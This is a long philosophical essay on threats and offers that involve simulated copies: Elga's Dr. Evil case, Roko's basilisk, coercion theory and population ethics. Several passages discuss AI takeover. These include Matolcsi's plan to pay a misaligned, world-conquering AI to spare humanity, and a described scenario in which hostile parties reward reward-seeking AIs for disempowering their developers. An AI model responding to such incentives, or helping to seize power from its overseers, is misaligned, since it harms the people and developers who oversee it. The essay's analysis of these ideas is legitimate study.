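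Elga argues that Dr. Evil's uncertainty should follow a principle he calls Indifference, under which two predicaments get equal credence, or degree of belief, if they belong to the same possible world and are indistinguishable from the inside. Nobody has to give even odds to being a brain in a vat in an otherwise empty universe, because that would be a different possible world, and one can have good reasons for thinking it unlikely. Dr. Evil knows that his world contains one Dr. Evil on the moon and one Dup in a laboratory, but he doesn't know which of them he is, so under Indifference he should give the two possibilities equal credence.

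To defend the principle, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps. The next morning Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. During the night the researchers also toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads, which has no effect on the duplication. Elga makes three claims about how confident Al should be, on waking, that the coin landed heads:

1. His credence should be 10 per cent.
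2. It should still be 10 per cent on the supposition that he is Al, because the coin has nothing to do with who he is.
3. It should still be 10 per cent on the supposition that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

Elga supports the last claim, which he admits is controversial, with a variant in which the coin toss determines who wakes up. On heads the researchers let Al wake and put the duplicate into a coma, and on tails they do the reverse. Whoever wakes is in exactly the position that claim 3 describes. Al knew the night before that somebody would wake in this state however the coin fell, so Elga thinks that Al learns nothing about the coin by waking. If Al trusted his memories instead, he would wake relieved to have escaped the coma, but the duplicate would feel the same relief, and nine times out of ten the person who woke would be the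 duplicate.

Claims 2 and 3 can both hold only if "tails, and I am Al" is as likely as "tails, and I am the duplicate", which makes each 45 per cent. By claim 2, "heads, and I am Al" must be a tenth of Al's total chance of being Al, so it is 5 per cent. That leaves 5 per cent for "heads, and I am the duplicate", and Al's total chance of being Al is 50 per cent.

### More copies and more doubt

Suppose the Force makes *N* duplicates, and all of them read the message. By Indifference, the reader's credence that he is a duplicate is *N*/(*N* + 1), and his credence that he is the original is 1/(*N* + 1). Let *L* be what the original loses by surrendering and *T* what a duplicate suffers for refusing. A duplicate loses nothing by surrendering, because he has no battlestation. So

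expected loss from refusing = *N* × *T*/(*N* + 1)

expected loss from surrendering = *L*/(*N* + 1)

and surrender is better whenever *N* × *T* is greater than *L*. With one duplicate, the torture has to be worse than the loss of the plan. With a thousand, it only has to be more than a thousandth as bad, so a threatener with enough copies could make do with a mild punishment.

This calculation assumes that the target cares only about himself, that the copies can feel, and that he fully believes the message. If computers can't produce feeling, a target who feels anything knows he isn't running on one, so a threat to simulate him gives him no selfish reason to comply.

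Dropping the assumption of complete belief changes how the threat scales. Let *c* be the target's credence that the message is true, and suppose that if it is false there are no duplicates and refusing costs nothing. Surrender is then better when

*c* × *T* > *L* × (1 − *c* + 1/*N*).

| Credence that the message is true | 1 copy | 100 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | Torture must be more than 1 times as bad as surrender | 0.01 times | 0.000001 times |
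| 50 per cent | 3 times | 1.02 times | About 1 time |
| 1 per cent | 199 times | 100 times | About 99 times |

In the alien story, the threateners could overcome Fred's doubts by adding victims. When the target may be a copy, adding copies soon stops helping, because it can only make him surer that, if the message is true, he is a copy. A threatener who faces a sceptical target would do better to make the punishment worse.

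The formula relies on a modest reading of Indifference, on which the number of copies doesn't affect how likely the message is to be true. Saad calls such a principle "bland" because it divides credence only among places within a given hypothesis about the world. He also discusses stronger principles that favour hypotheses with more observers. If the target weights each hypothesis by the number of people it puts in his situation, surrender is better whenever *c* × *N* × *T* exceeds *L*, and enough extra copies can outweigh any fixed doubt. But this weighting also makes a message more believable when it claims more copies. A target who started with a credence of 1 per cent would become 99.99 per cent sure of the message merely because it mentioned a million copies. Hanson's penalty, which makes claims of power over many people less believable, has the opposite effect.

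Elga notes that Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats on the battlestation, each in a state matching his own and each facing torture if it ever surrendered. On reading the message, he would then think he was probably one of them. The Force could respond with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions. If Dr. Evil has *M* brains that suffer for surrendering and the Force has *N* that suffer equally for refusing, surrender is better only when (*N* − *M*) × *T* is greater than *L*. Elga is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth could depend on a "brain race", but he accepts that his principle has this consequence. The side with more hardware would have the advantage, whether or not it was defending the Earth.

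### Objections to even odds

Some critics object that the coma case assumes what Elga wants to prove. Suppose Al is 90 per cent confident that he is Al before he considers the coma. "Heads, and I am Al" then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, and "tails, and I am the duplicate" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1, which is also 0.09. When he finds himself awake, only these two possibilities remain, so his credence in heads should rise from 10 to 50 per cent. It stays at 10 per cent only if he gave himself even odds of being Al to begin with. These critics still consider even odds a reasonable default when nothing favours either answer, but they deny that Elga has shown them to be compulsory. Elga has responded that claim 3 has some appeal of its own and can stand as a premise.

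In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), Weatherson rejects even the default. He distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk because she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same chance, but someone wondering whether a nuclear weapon will hit an American city this century faces uncertainty because she has no good reason to settle on a precise probability. Weatherson thinks that Al's ignorance of who he is resembles the nuclear case, and that Elga turns this ignorance into a precise guide to action.

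This also gives him a reason to reject claim 3. Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number in a six-horse race. His neighbour Jane knows his method but nothing about horses. At first she thinks there is a one in six chance that the die landed on two. Then she hears Mack celebrating a win, so she knows that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won. Since she had no precise credence that horse two won, she no longer has a precise credence that the die landed on two. In the same way, when Al wakes in the coma case, he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. Since he has no precise credence about who he is, he no longer has one about the coin.

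Weatherson would represent such beliefs as ranges of probability. Al could treat the two possibilities alike by giving each a range of 20 to 80 per cent. If Dr. Evil did the same, surrendering would be better across the whole range only if the torture was more than four times as bad as losing the plan, and refusing would be better only if it was less than a quarter as bad. Between those limits the calculation doesn't settle the choice, though he might still surrender out of caution.

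Weatherson also argues that Indifference leads to paradox when there could be infinitely many copies. He imagines that Dr. Evil makes an endless series of duplicates of an immortal woman called Morgan and wipes their memories every fifty years. Each duplicate has her place in the series written invisibly on her left leg and the number of wipes so far on her right. Whatever the left number is, infinitely many possible right numbers are larger and only finitely many are not, so Morgan should be certain that the right number is larger. But the same reasoning, starting from the right number, implies that she should be certain the left one is larger. Weatherson admits that the argument isn't decisive, because Elga could reject the rule of probability that turns the puzzle into a contradiction.

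A real threatener would have a finite computer, and Weatherson also offers a case for that situation. Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it shows six. Otherwise he sets Odysseus aside, makes two duplicates and rolls once for both. He doubles the number of new duplicates each round until a six appears, then tortures everyone in that round. Anyone facing a roll seems to have a one in six chance of torture. But if the game ends in the first round, Dr. Evil tortures one Odysseus out of one. If it ends in the second, he tortures two out of three, and in the third, four out of seven. The proportion is always above half, so Indifference seems to put the chance of torture above half. The paradox requires that an endless game be possible, even though its probability is zero.

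These cases are a stronger objection to Indifference as a universal law than to its use on Dr. Evil, who knows exactly how many copies there are. The threat can also work without even odds. If he is 90 per cent sure that he is the original, he should still surrender if torture is more than nine times as bad as losing the plan. Someone who thinks he should stay certain that he is the original could appeal to a theory of evidence on which Dr. Evil knows he is on the moon. But Dup would find the same reasoning just as convincing, and the Force would torture him for acting on it.

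### Refusing before the copies exist

Dr. Evil might have protected himself by committing, before the message arrived, to ignore any such message. He was still sure then that he was the original, and with this commitment the original would have kept his battlestation whatever the Force did to the copies. Each copy would have inherited the commitment. If the Force had been able to see that he was committed, it would have had no reason to make copies.

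But the reader of the message no longer shares the interests of the man who made the resolution. Wei Dai and Anthony DiGiovanni discussed this kind of conflict in the comments on Matolcsi (2024), *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a LessWrong post about promises to AI systems. In their example, a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him when they reach a cash machine. Before the rescue, the traveller wants to be someone who will pay, but at the cash machine he would be better off keeping his money. Under updateless decision theory he should pay, because the theory recommends whatever policy would have looked best before he learned where he was. For the same reason, it recommends that a selfish Dr. Evil refuse. DiGiovanni rejects the theory because he sees no independent reason for the later self to follow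 the earlier one's policy. Wei Dai considers it better than any other specific approach he knows, but he no longer fully endorses it.

Resolving in advance to refuse can fail even for someone who accepts the theory. If the threatener makes the copies without checking the target's policy, or in spite of it, a target who cares about his copies has condemned them to torture by refusing. If he can't bind himself, his resolution may give way when the message arrives. The defence also requires that he was at some point confident of being the original. Some people have never been confident of that, because they accept the simulation argument. As Saad summarises it, if some beings like us go on to create a great many simulated beings like us, then most beings like us are simulated, and we should think that we probably are too. A target who accepts this must wonder whether he is a copy even while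 he is resolving to refuse.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known threat of this kind, Roko's basilisk, has no sender. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko imagined a future AI that wants to do as much good as possible. The sooner it exists, the more people it can save, so it would want people in its past to have worked harder to build it. Roko suggested that it might therefore punish those who had known it was possible and failed to help. Many of them would be dead by then, but the AI could simulate them and punish the simulated copies. Someone who has heard the argument might, like Dup, be one of the copies, and may feel that he had better start helping. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it on the site for several years, which helped make it famous. The argument is named after the mythical reptile that kills with a look, because the threat is supposed to apply only to people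 who know about it.

Most people who have analysed Roko's argument think it fails, chiefly because the AI would have no reason to carry out the punishment. Once the AI exists, punishing a simulation would use computing power but couldn't make anyone have built it sooner. Roko would answer that the AI might follow an updateless policy, and punish because people in the past would have predicted this and obeyed. But those people can't inspect a program that nobody has written, whereas the Force can send Dr. Evil a message that he has reason to trust. Their fear depends on blog posts and speculation, and would be the same whether or not the AI eventually punished anyone.

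Refusal also works better here than it does for Dr. Evil. If people ignore the argument, an AI with this policy gains nothing and uses resources to punish them, so it would do better without the policy. There is also no reason to single out this AI. Another might punish people who *did* help to build dangerous machines, and an AI that wanted to do good would obviously object to torturing anyone.

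None of this makes the probability exactly zero. If a reader gives the story a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and complying would mean spending his life and savings on AI research, the punishment would have to be about a million times worse than that sacrifice to give him a reason to comply. A long enough torture could be that bad, which makes the basilisk another case of Pascal's mugging. A reader who doesn't let tiny probabilities of enormous harm dominate his decisions can dismiss it.

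### Deterrence and good news

Saad's suggestion that simulated punishment could restrain a would-be tyrant depends on Elga's argument. Unless the threat deters every copy, whoever runs the simulations will have to hurt minds that can suffer. A tyrant with enough computers could also start a brain race by rewarding simulated tyrants who seize power.

Saad considers a gentler version in which people commit to running simulations for their own benefit. In a "salvation simulation", minds like ours would be safe from catastrophe even though their evidence suggested otherwise. If we set up a fund to run many of these once the technology existed, we would have some reason to think we were already in one. This counts in favour of the fund on evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory recommends the act that tends to bring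 about good outcomes, so it gives us little reason to pay for news about a fact that nobody can change. Saad thinks we should be unsure which theory is right. He also warns that the plan can do little about catastrophes that would strike before anyone could build the simulations.

### Matolcsi's offer to an AI

Stuart Armstrong and other writers on AI have borrowed Elga's structure. Armstrong applied it to a confined AI and its keeper. Matolcsi uses it to protect humanity from an AI that has taken over the world and has goals its makers didn't intend. He traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted to an online forum in 2007.

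His plan depends on humanity surviving in some other possible course of events, building an AI that shares human values, and settling a large part of the universe. These humans would run many simulations of societies about to build their first powerful AI, and watch what each AI did if it took over. To pass, an AI would have to leave people free on Earth and change its own code so that it would protect them for at least a billion years. It would have to do this before it became clever enough to tell whether it was in a simulation. If it passed, the humans would reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that harmed people, or started testing whether its world was real, could expect at most a server to run on.

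An AI that really had taken over would not know whether it was in one of these simulations. Suppose it wants as many planets as possible and assigns probability *q* to being tested. If it spares humanity, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is simulated. It should therefore spare humanity when 10*q* > 1 − *q*, that is, when *q* is above one in eleven.

Matolcsi insists that this is an offer, not a threat. He wants every simulated AI to be better off for having existed, partly on moral grounds and partly so that an AI with a policy of refusing threats has no reason to refuse. The distinction is less clear in his plan for an AI that cares only about its own survival. He would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human values, give it a 50 per cent chance if it merely spared people, and at most 25 per cent if it harmed them needlessly.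 The AI may still gain by existing, but warning it that it may be switched off for not cooperating is close to threatening to delete it.

Under the plan, successful humans would give up ten planets in their world for every one that an AI spared in another. Matolcsi concedes that this is a bad trade for someone who only wants to maximize total happiness. Protecting Earth might also slow the AI's expansion into space. He estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach. That is far more than ten planets, but he thinks enough people would be willing to make up for it.

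### Soares's objections

Matolcsi was answering Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had argued that clever simulation arguments won't save humanity from such an AI. By Matolcsi's account, Soares held that people with present technology can't fool a superintelligence, that they can't buy half the universe by offering less than half, and that a smart AI might refuse to give in to threats of torture. Matolcsi accepts most of this but replies that his simulators would have far better technology, ask for one planet and make no threats.

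Soares answered in the comments that the argument depends on whether the humans who succeed can offer the AI enough to make it spare the others, and that the simulations add nothing to it. He framed this in terms of the branches into which the world divides on one interpretation of quantum mechanics. If humanity in a losing branch would have needed 75 coincidences, each with even odds, to win, the winning branches would have only about one part in 4 × 10^22 of the total weight. Even if the winners offered everything they had, they would struggle to secure a single star for the losers. Humans in more distant branches might be able to offer more, but they would have a vast number of other doomed civilisations to consider. Other AIs might also make offers for the same planet.

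Matolcsi and another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, replied that 75 coincidences could change more than Soares allowed. They argued that a single chance event can change who is born, and that people already alive when the branches divided would have a personal reason to help their counterparts. Soares agreed that 75 coincidences starting fifty years earlier would very likely be enough to change the outcome, but he remained doubtful about branches that divide shortly before the disaster. He thought it at least as likely that nearby aliens would buy copies of human brain states. If distant parties outbid those aliens, he thought the bidders were more likely to be a coalition of kind aliens than humans from other branches.

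Lucius Bushnaq raised the brain race again, arguing that an AI that expects to win can plan to simulate enough young AIs that its younger self can confidently ignore humanity's offer. It would have more resources for this than the few humans who succeed. Matolcsi replied that the reward takes more resources than the simulation. An AI that values every planet equally would not give up several planets to gain one, whereas some humans would.

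Wei Dai pointed out that nothing people do today can bind their successors to honour Matolcsi's promise. He compared it to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi answered that an adult probably would keep such a vow if it covered only a hundred-millionth of his wealth. Wei Dai was not persuaded, because he expects future people to feel little obligation to their past selves and to have other uses for every planet. The AI would have to guess who was right, and its doubt would lower its credence *q*.

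If the plan worked, it would prevent extinction but not existential catastrophe as Ord defines it. Humanity would keep one planet and permanently lose the rest of the universe, along with its power to decide its own future. Many people might also die during the AI's takeover, since Matolcsi expects it to prioritize winning over avoiding any deduction from its reward.

An AI that responds to such promises might also respond to promises from hostile parties. *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (2026), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers AIs that seek reward. A hostile country could claim that it would later reward or simulate such an AI depending on whether it had helped disempower its developers. An AI that had already seized power could do the same to earlier systems, which would be Roko's basilisk with a machine as its target. The post describes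 it as "worryingly likely" that reward-seeking AIs could be influenced in this way, and the available countermeasures as somewhat unreliable. These AIs could receive an explicit offer from someone who already existed, which Roko's readers could not.

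## Threats to stop, delete or never create simulated minds

Matolcsi insisted that his plan was an offer, yet part of it came close to threatening to delete an AI that wanted only to survive. Anyone who means to refuse threats but accept trades has to tell the two apart, and this is hardest when someone proposes to hold back something good. Alice could do that to Bob in three ways:

- Ending lives: a million happy minds already run on her machines, and she will delete them if he votes for the treaty.
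- Cancelling lives: she plans to create a million happy minds next year, and will drop the plan if he votes for the treaty.
- Withdrawing a reward: she has promised to scan Bob's brain and give him a long, happy life on her machines, and will go back on this if he votes for the treaty.

Deleting the minds would harm a million people who already exist, while cancelling a plan to create minds would harm no one, unless people who never live can be victims. If Alice withdraws the reward, Bob loses out, provided the mind on her machines would have been him. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively hold that it would, and compare becoming such a mind to waking from a coma.

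On the same reasoning, stopping a digital mind doesn't necessarily kill it. If Alice halts the program but keeps the file, she can restart it later, and the mind will have lost no more than a patient who spends that time unconscious. Erasing every copy of the file would be more like killing the mind.

### When holding something back is a threat

Most of the modern debate starts from "Coercion", an essay that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the simplified version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives, Alice coerces Bob if and only if:

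1. She aims to keep him from doing something.
2. She communicates a claim to him.
3. The claim indicates that if he does it, she will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less desirable to him than not doing it.
4. He finds the claim credible.
5. He doesn't do it.
6. Part of his reason is to make the consequence less likely.

The consequence only has to make the vote less desirable to Bob, so harm to strangers is enough if he cares about them. Under the fifth condition, a threat he defies is only attempted coercion. Kiener reports in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that most theorists agree with Nozick on this, though others think of coercion as a technique that someone can use without success.

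An ordinary offer can have the same form as a threat. A robber will hurt a passer-by if and only if she keeps her money, and a travel agent will supply a holiday if and only if the customer pays. Philosophers tell them apart by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, which is how things would be without the proposal. The robber is making a threat because people who keep their money don't normally get hurt, whereas the agent is making an offer because people who don't pay normally go without a holiday.

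Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". But "expected" can refer to what we predict people will do or what we think they ought to do. In one of his examples, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning says he will skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the owner is threatening him.

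The predicted course of events can also be the baseline for deciding whether a proposal is a threat. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses Nozick's case of a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 but now also demands that the addict perform an unpleasant task. We may suppose that morality requires the dealer to sell nothing. But the addict prefers the usual sale to no sale, so Nozick compares the new demand with the usual sale and counts it as a threat.

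### One proposal under two baselines

Suppose Alice tells Bob that she will create the million happy minds if and only if he votes against the treaty. She has already announced the project and begun buying machines for it, so the baseline prediction is that the minds will exist. Alice has made a threat, because if Bob votes for the treaty, there will be a million fewer happy lives than in the baseline.

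If nobody has a duty to create happy people, the moral baseline includes no new lives. Voting for the treaty then leaves Bob at the baseline, while voting against it adds a million lives, so Alice's same proposal is now an offer.

A different moral theory would reverse that conclusion. Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) mentions in a footnote that some people would define the moral baseline by maximising utility as well as by rights. If Alice ought to create as much happiness as she can, she is obliged to create those minds even if she never planned to.

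| | Alice has no duty to create the minds | Alice has a duty to create them |
|---|---|---|
| **She had planned to create them** | Threat on the predicted baseline, offer on the moral one | Threat on both |
| **She had no such plan** | Offer on both | Offer on the predicted baseline, threat on the moral one |

If Bob wants the minds to exist, he prefers any baseline that contains them. Under Nozick's rule, Alice is therefore threatening him if she had planned to run them or had a duty to, but not otherwise.

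Nozick's critics would classify the cases in this table in different ways. Michael Gorr argued that the recipient's preferences should decide whether a proposal is a threat, even when the two baselines agree. Alice would then be threatening Bob in all four cases, just because Bob would like the minds to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people would also like free electricity, but a company doesn't coerce its customers by cutting off those who won't pay.

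*Coercion* (2026), an ethics course handout, reports Harry Frankfurt's objection to the predicted baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they expected, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Alice could similarly say that she used to give happy lives away and now wants something in return.

In Alan Wertheimer's theory, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, and it coerces him only if he has no reasonable choice but to give in. Bob has no obvious right to have Alice create strangers, so she could cancel her project without coercing him. But according to Kiener, some theorists think a legitimate act can become illegitimate when someone ties it to an improper demand, as when a blackmailer threatens to report a real crime unless the criminal joins a clinical trial. Alice may therefore be free to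 drop the project and still do wrong by trading that decision for a vote.

The existing minds have a stronger complaint. Suppose Alice blocks their transfer to anyone else's computers and offers to keep running them if they work for her. She says they should be grateful because she owes them nothing. Zimmerman argued that an offer can be coercive if the person making it prevents the recipient from getting something better. On that view, we should compare Alice's offer with the life these minds could have if she let them leave.

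The promised reward is a simpler case. If Alice offers Bob a digital life in return for his vote and he votes the other way, he has turned down an offer and is no worse off than before. But if he has already earned that life by doing something else for her, and she now says she will withhold it unless he votes her way, she is making a threat, because both baselines include the reward.

The predicted baseline seems the most useful for a target who wants to avoid encouraging extortion, but it needs one correction. Announcing a plan is easy, so someone could announce a simulation of a million happy minds just to threaten to cancel it. As with the noisy neighbour, Bob should ask whether Alice would have started the project if nobody could pay to save it. If not, he loses nothing by refusing her.

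### What population ethics implies

Whether Alice is making a threat or an offer, how much Bob should mind if the minds never exist depends on population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist. On the total view, the outcome with more total welfare is better, so a million happy lives that never begin are as great a loss as a million that end with the same amount of happiness still ahead of them.

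On person-affecting views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so cancelling the plan does not harm the minds that never exist. Taken strictly, these views also make it hard to say that Alice leaves a miserable mind worse off by creating it, since it would not otherwise have existed. To avoid this result, many philosophers accept an asymmetry, on which the misery in a life is a reason not to create it but the happiness in a life is no reason to create it. Saad also discusses downside-focused theories, which put more weight on preventing bad things than on bringing about good ones.

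| | Total view | Person-affecting view with the asymmetry | Downside-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deleting a million happy minds** | A great loss, unless equally happy minds replace them | A great loss to each of them | A loss, but a smaller one than equal suffering |
| **Never creating a million happy minds** | A great loss | No loss | Little or no loss |
| **Withdrawing a reward Bob has earned** | A loss of Bob's future happiness | A loss to Bob | A loss, but a smaller one than equal suffering |
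| **Running a million miserable minds** | Very bad | Very bad | Worst of all |

A threat to run miserable minds therefore gives people a reason to comply on all three views, while a threat not to create happy ones gives them much reason only on the total view. Someone who accepts the asymmetry should take deletion more seriously than a supporter of the total view does. If Alice erased a million minds and started a million equally happy ones, total happiness would be unchanged, but the minds she erased would still have lost their lives.

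Supporters of the total view can also defend against a threat by replacing the lost minds. If Alice cancels her project, Bob can make up the loss by persuading someone else to create a million happy minds, unless she controls all the suitable computers. On the total view, extra happiness could also balance the suffering of a million miserable minds, but people who accept the asymmetry would not see new happy lives as compensation.

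Saad also describes the possibility that each additional good adds less value when there are already many goods, while additional suffering stays just as bad. Suppose *n* million happy lives are worth √*n* and *n* million miserable ones are worth −*n*. In an empty world, creating a million happy lives would be as good as creating a million miserable ones would be bad. But if ten billion happy minds already existed, another million would add only about 0.005, while a million miserable ones would still subtract 1. Threats to withhold happy lives would therefore weaken as the world filled with happy minds, but threats to create miserable ones would not.

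Moral uncertainty narrows the gap somewhat. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, a forum post that condenses a paper by Shulman and Bostrom, argues that we should put at least some value on creating happy minds because doing so might be good. If Bob gives the total view a 10 per cent chance of being right, he might treat the cancelled million as a loss of 100,000. That assumes he can measure value on the same scale across rival moral theories, which many philosophers doubt. Discounting the loss this way also lets Alice offset his doubt by promising more minds, much as Pascal's mugger did.

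Threats to withhold simulations may be easier to believe, however, even though they sway fewer people. Alice would need machines and electricity to run a million miserable minds, whereas cancelling a project would save her both. Someone who deletes minds can even gain from it. Bostrom and Shulman note that a conqueror who replaced a population of digital minds and left the hardware intact would take over its productive capacity, whereas massacring a human population destroys much of what a country can produce.

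### When withholding would be an existential loss

Adding or removing a million minds would hardly alter humanity's long-term prospects, but the stakes would be far higher if someone could withhold most of the digital minds that might ever live. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiaries" for minds that are better than humans at turning resources into well-being. Saad thinks that much of the future's positive expected value lies in scenarios with large virtual paradises. Digital minds would probably be cheaper to produce than human minds and much faster, so if they can have experiences, they could have far more of them. A civilisation might gain still more by staying nearly inactive until the universe has cooled and computing takes less energy. Saad suggests that such a civilisation might support trillions of minds with superhuman welfare, even with only the resources of our solar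 system.

Bostrom and Shulman compare giving all future resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. On the total view, the third option is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary humans may find it at least 90 per cent as desirable as having everything themselves, because a world with digital minds would be very rich.

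Suppose a super-beneficiary gets 1,000 times as much welfare as a human from the same resources. If someone threatened to keep all resources for humans forever, a supporter of the total view would stand to lose 99.9 per cent of the future's potential value, while someone who cared only about humans would lose nothing. If the happiness of future digital minds is part of humanity's potential, carrying out this threat would be an existential catastrophe even if every living human stayed safe and prosperous.

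To cause a loss on that scale, the threatener would have to withhold the minds permanently and stop anyone else from creating them. A temporary ban would do much less damage, since supporters of the total view don't care when good lives take place. A permanent ban may be possible. Bostrom and Shulman think that advanced AI could make institutions extremely stable, because a government could copy minds committed to enforcing its laws exactly, whether it wanted to protect minorities or preserve a tyranny. But anyone powerful enough to control the whole future would have little left to demand from others. The threat makes more sense between two powers that each control a large part of the future's resources, though each could then withhold only its own part.

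A promise to create minds could be more dangerous than a threat. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* explains that a total utilitarian who thinks we must maximise value would probably have to give super-beneficiaries all of society's resources, even though humans would then die out. This utilitarian ought to accept an offer to create such minds in return for everything humanity has. Most other moral theories would forbid taking people's resources for this purpose. If the machines turned out to feel nothing, humanity would have died out for nobody's benefit. Saad writes that a galactic civilisation of unconscious machines would arguably be as bad as extinction, and suggests creating both biological and digital paradises while we don't know whether machines can be conscious.

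### If we are the simulated minds

Our own minds could also be deleted if our world is a simulation, because whoever runs it could end it. Greene (2018) notes in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that Bostrom, in his 2002 list of existential risks, ranked a simulation shutdown third among the most probable causes of human extinction. According to Harris's *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Bostrom puts the chance that we live in a simulation at about 20 per cent and the philosopher David Chalmers puts it at about 25 per cent.

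Greene worries mainly about ancestor simulations, in which an advanced civilisation recreates its own history. If the people in such a simulation built ancestor simulations too, the outermost computer would have to run every level, with no obvious limit. Programmers today usually stop a program that enters an endless loop or exhausts its memory. The simulators could instead alter the simulated people so that they no longer wanted to build ancestor simulations, but this would spoil the simulation as a study of history. Greene therefore thinks the simulators might well end it.

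He illustrates the problem with Margaret, a computer scientist whose program will run millions of simulations of her own past. To prevent endless nesting, it ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret runs the program herself. Greene scores running it in the unsimulated world as 1, running it inside a simulation as −1 and not running it as 0. Margaret expects her copies to reason as she does, so if she decides to run it, she should think that she is almost certainly a copy. With a million copies the expected score is

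(1 − 1,000,000)/1,000,001 ≈ −0.999998.

According to evidential decision theory, she therefore shouldn't run it. On some accounts, causal decision theory gives no stable answer, because the program looks more dangerous as she becomes more confident that she will run it, and safer as she becomes less confident.

Greene argues that we are in much the same position as Margaret, since scientists don't run an experiment unless the chance that it would destroy us is extremely small. He admits that this involves speculating about the simulators' habits. The simulators might also want to see what happens when a simulated society starts building simulations, especially if they suspect that they are simulated too.

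Saad lists other possible triggers. The simulators might stop the program to end suffering, to contain a superintelligent system before it escaped, or because someone had won the game they were playing. They might also lose interest in us, or find us useless once we discovered that we were simulated. These possibilities give us little guidance, because avoiding one trigger might set off another. For example, if a civilisation avoided ambitious computing for fear of overloading the machine, its simulators might get bored and end the simulation.

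Saad adds that even an unavoidable risk of shutdown would weaken the case for giving priority to the far future. If the risk is one in 10,000 every year, our world's expected remaining lifetime is about 10,000 years, even if it could otherwise last far longer. The risk would also reduce the expected value of anything someone could threaten to withhold from that future. But this reduction applies only if we are simulated, so someone who puts the chance of that at 25 per cent should still give the distant future at least three-quarters of the expected value it would have without the risk.

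Shutdown may also be less bad than the destruction of an unsimulated world. Greene's paper reports a reviewer's suggestion that conscious life would continue outside the simulation, perhaps including beings very like us in similar simulations. Greene replies that if the universe is infinite, such life may also continue elsewhere after an unsimulated world is destroyed. Saad observes that, on a downside-focused view, ending the simulation could even be an improvement if it prevented enough suffering, but he warns that trying to end it too soon could be a grave moral error.

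None of these dangers is a threat in Nozick's sense. Greene's simulators have told us nothing and are not trying to influence what we do. If they end our world, they will do it to free up their computer or because their research is over. Avoiding ancestor simulations might be a sensible precaution, but it would not be giving in to a threat, and a policy of refusing threats would not protect us.

A message from the simulators could change that. If they said they would end our world unless we stopped building powerful computers, they would be making a threat, and few threateners could more credibly claim to be able to carry it out. If they had always planned to stop the program next year and offered to extend it in return for our obedience, they would be making an offer relative to the predicted baseline, which is what would have happened without the proposal. It could still also be a threat,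 as it is when Nozick's slave owner proposes to withhold a beating he had always planned, but that would depend on whether people who create conscious minds owe them continued life.

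## Game-theoretic models of when threats are made and carried out

Bob has some reason to doubt Alice's threat, because running the program after he had refused would leave her worse off. People still make threats like this and sometimes carry them out. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers several explanations, and a small model can represent most of them.

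### A threat nobody would want to carry out

Four quantities describe the threat:

- *d* is what Alice gains if Bob yields.
- *c* is what it costs her to carry out the threat.
- *D* is what Bob loses by yielding.
- *H* is how bad the executed threat would be for Bob, by his own values.

If Alice makes no threat, both get 0. *H* includes the suffering of the simulated minds only as far as Bob cares about it, so for General Thud it was zero.

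If Bob refuses, Alice can run the program and end up with −*c*, or drop the matter and end up with 0, so she does better to drop it. Bob can work this out beforehand, so he refuses. Alice can predict his refusal, so she never makes the threat. The economist Reinhard Selten turned this backward reasoning into a general test, called subgame perfect equilibrium. Alice's plan to run the program after a refusal fails the test, which requires each player's plan to be the best available at every stage of the game, even stages that nobody expects to reach.

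Commitment changes the result. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) notes that a person may want to bind himself to a threat he would never want to carry out, because the threat gets him what he wants even though carrying it out does not. He might stake his reputation on it, or hand the decision to an agent who is paid only for going through with it. A driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop leaves the other driver to prevent the crash. If Bob can see that Alice has committed herself, he must lose either *D* or *H*, and he yields when *H* is greater than *D*.

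Schelling observes that the more certain the punishment is, the less likely it is that anyone will have to inflict it. In this version, then, the only harm is the loss of the treaty.

A threat can also work without commitment if the threatener might act irrationally. In the model that Selten (1976) set out in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, a kidnapper demands a ransom *R* and the family offers an amount *C*. With probability *a*(1 − *C*/*R*), where *a* lies between 0 and 1, the kidnapper kills the hostage against his own interest. Full payment removes this danger, and an offer of nothing leaves it at *a*. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, restate Selten's result that the kidnapper does best by demanding

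*R* = *a*/(1 + *a*) × *W*/(1 − *q*),

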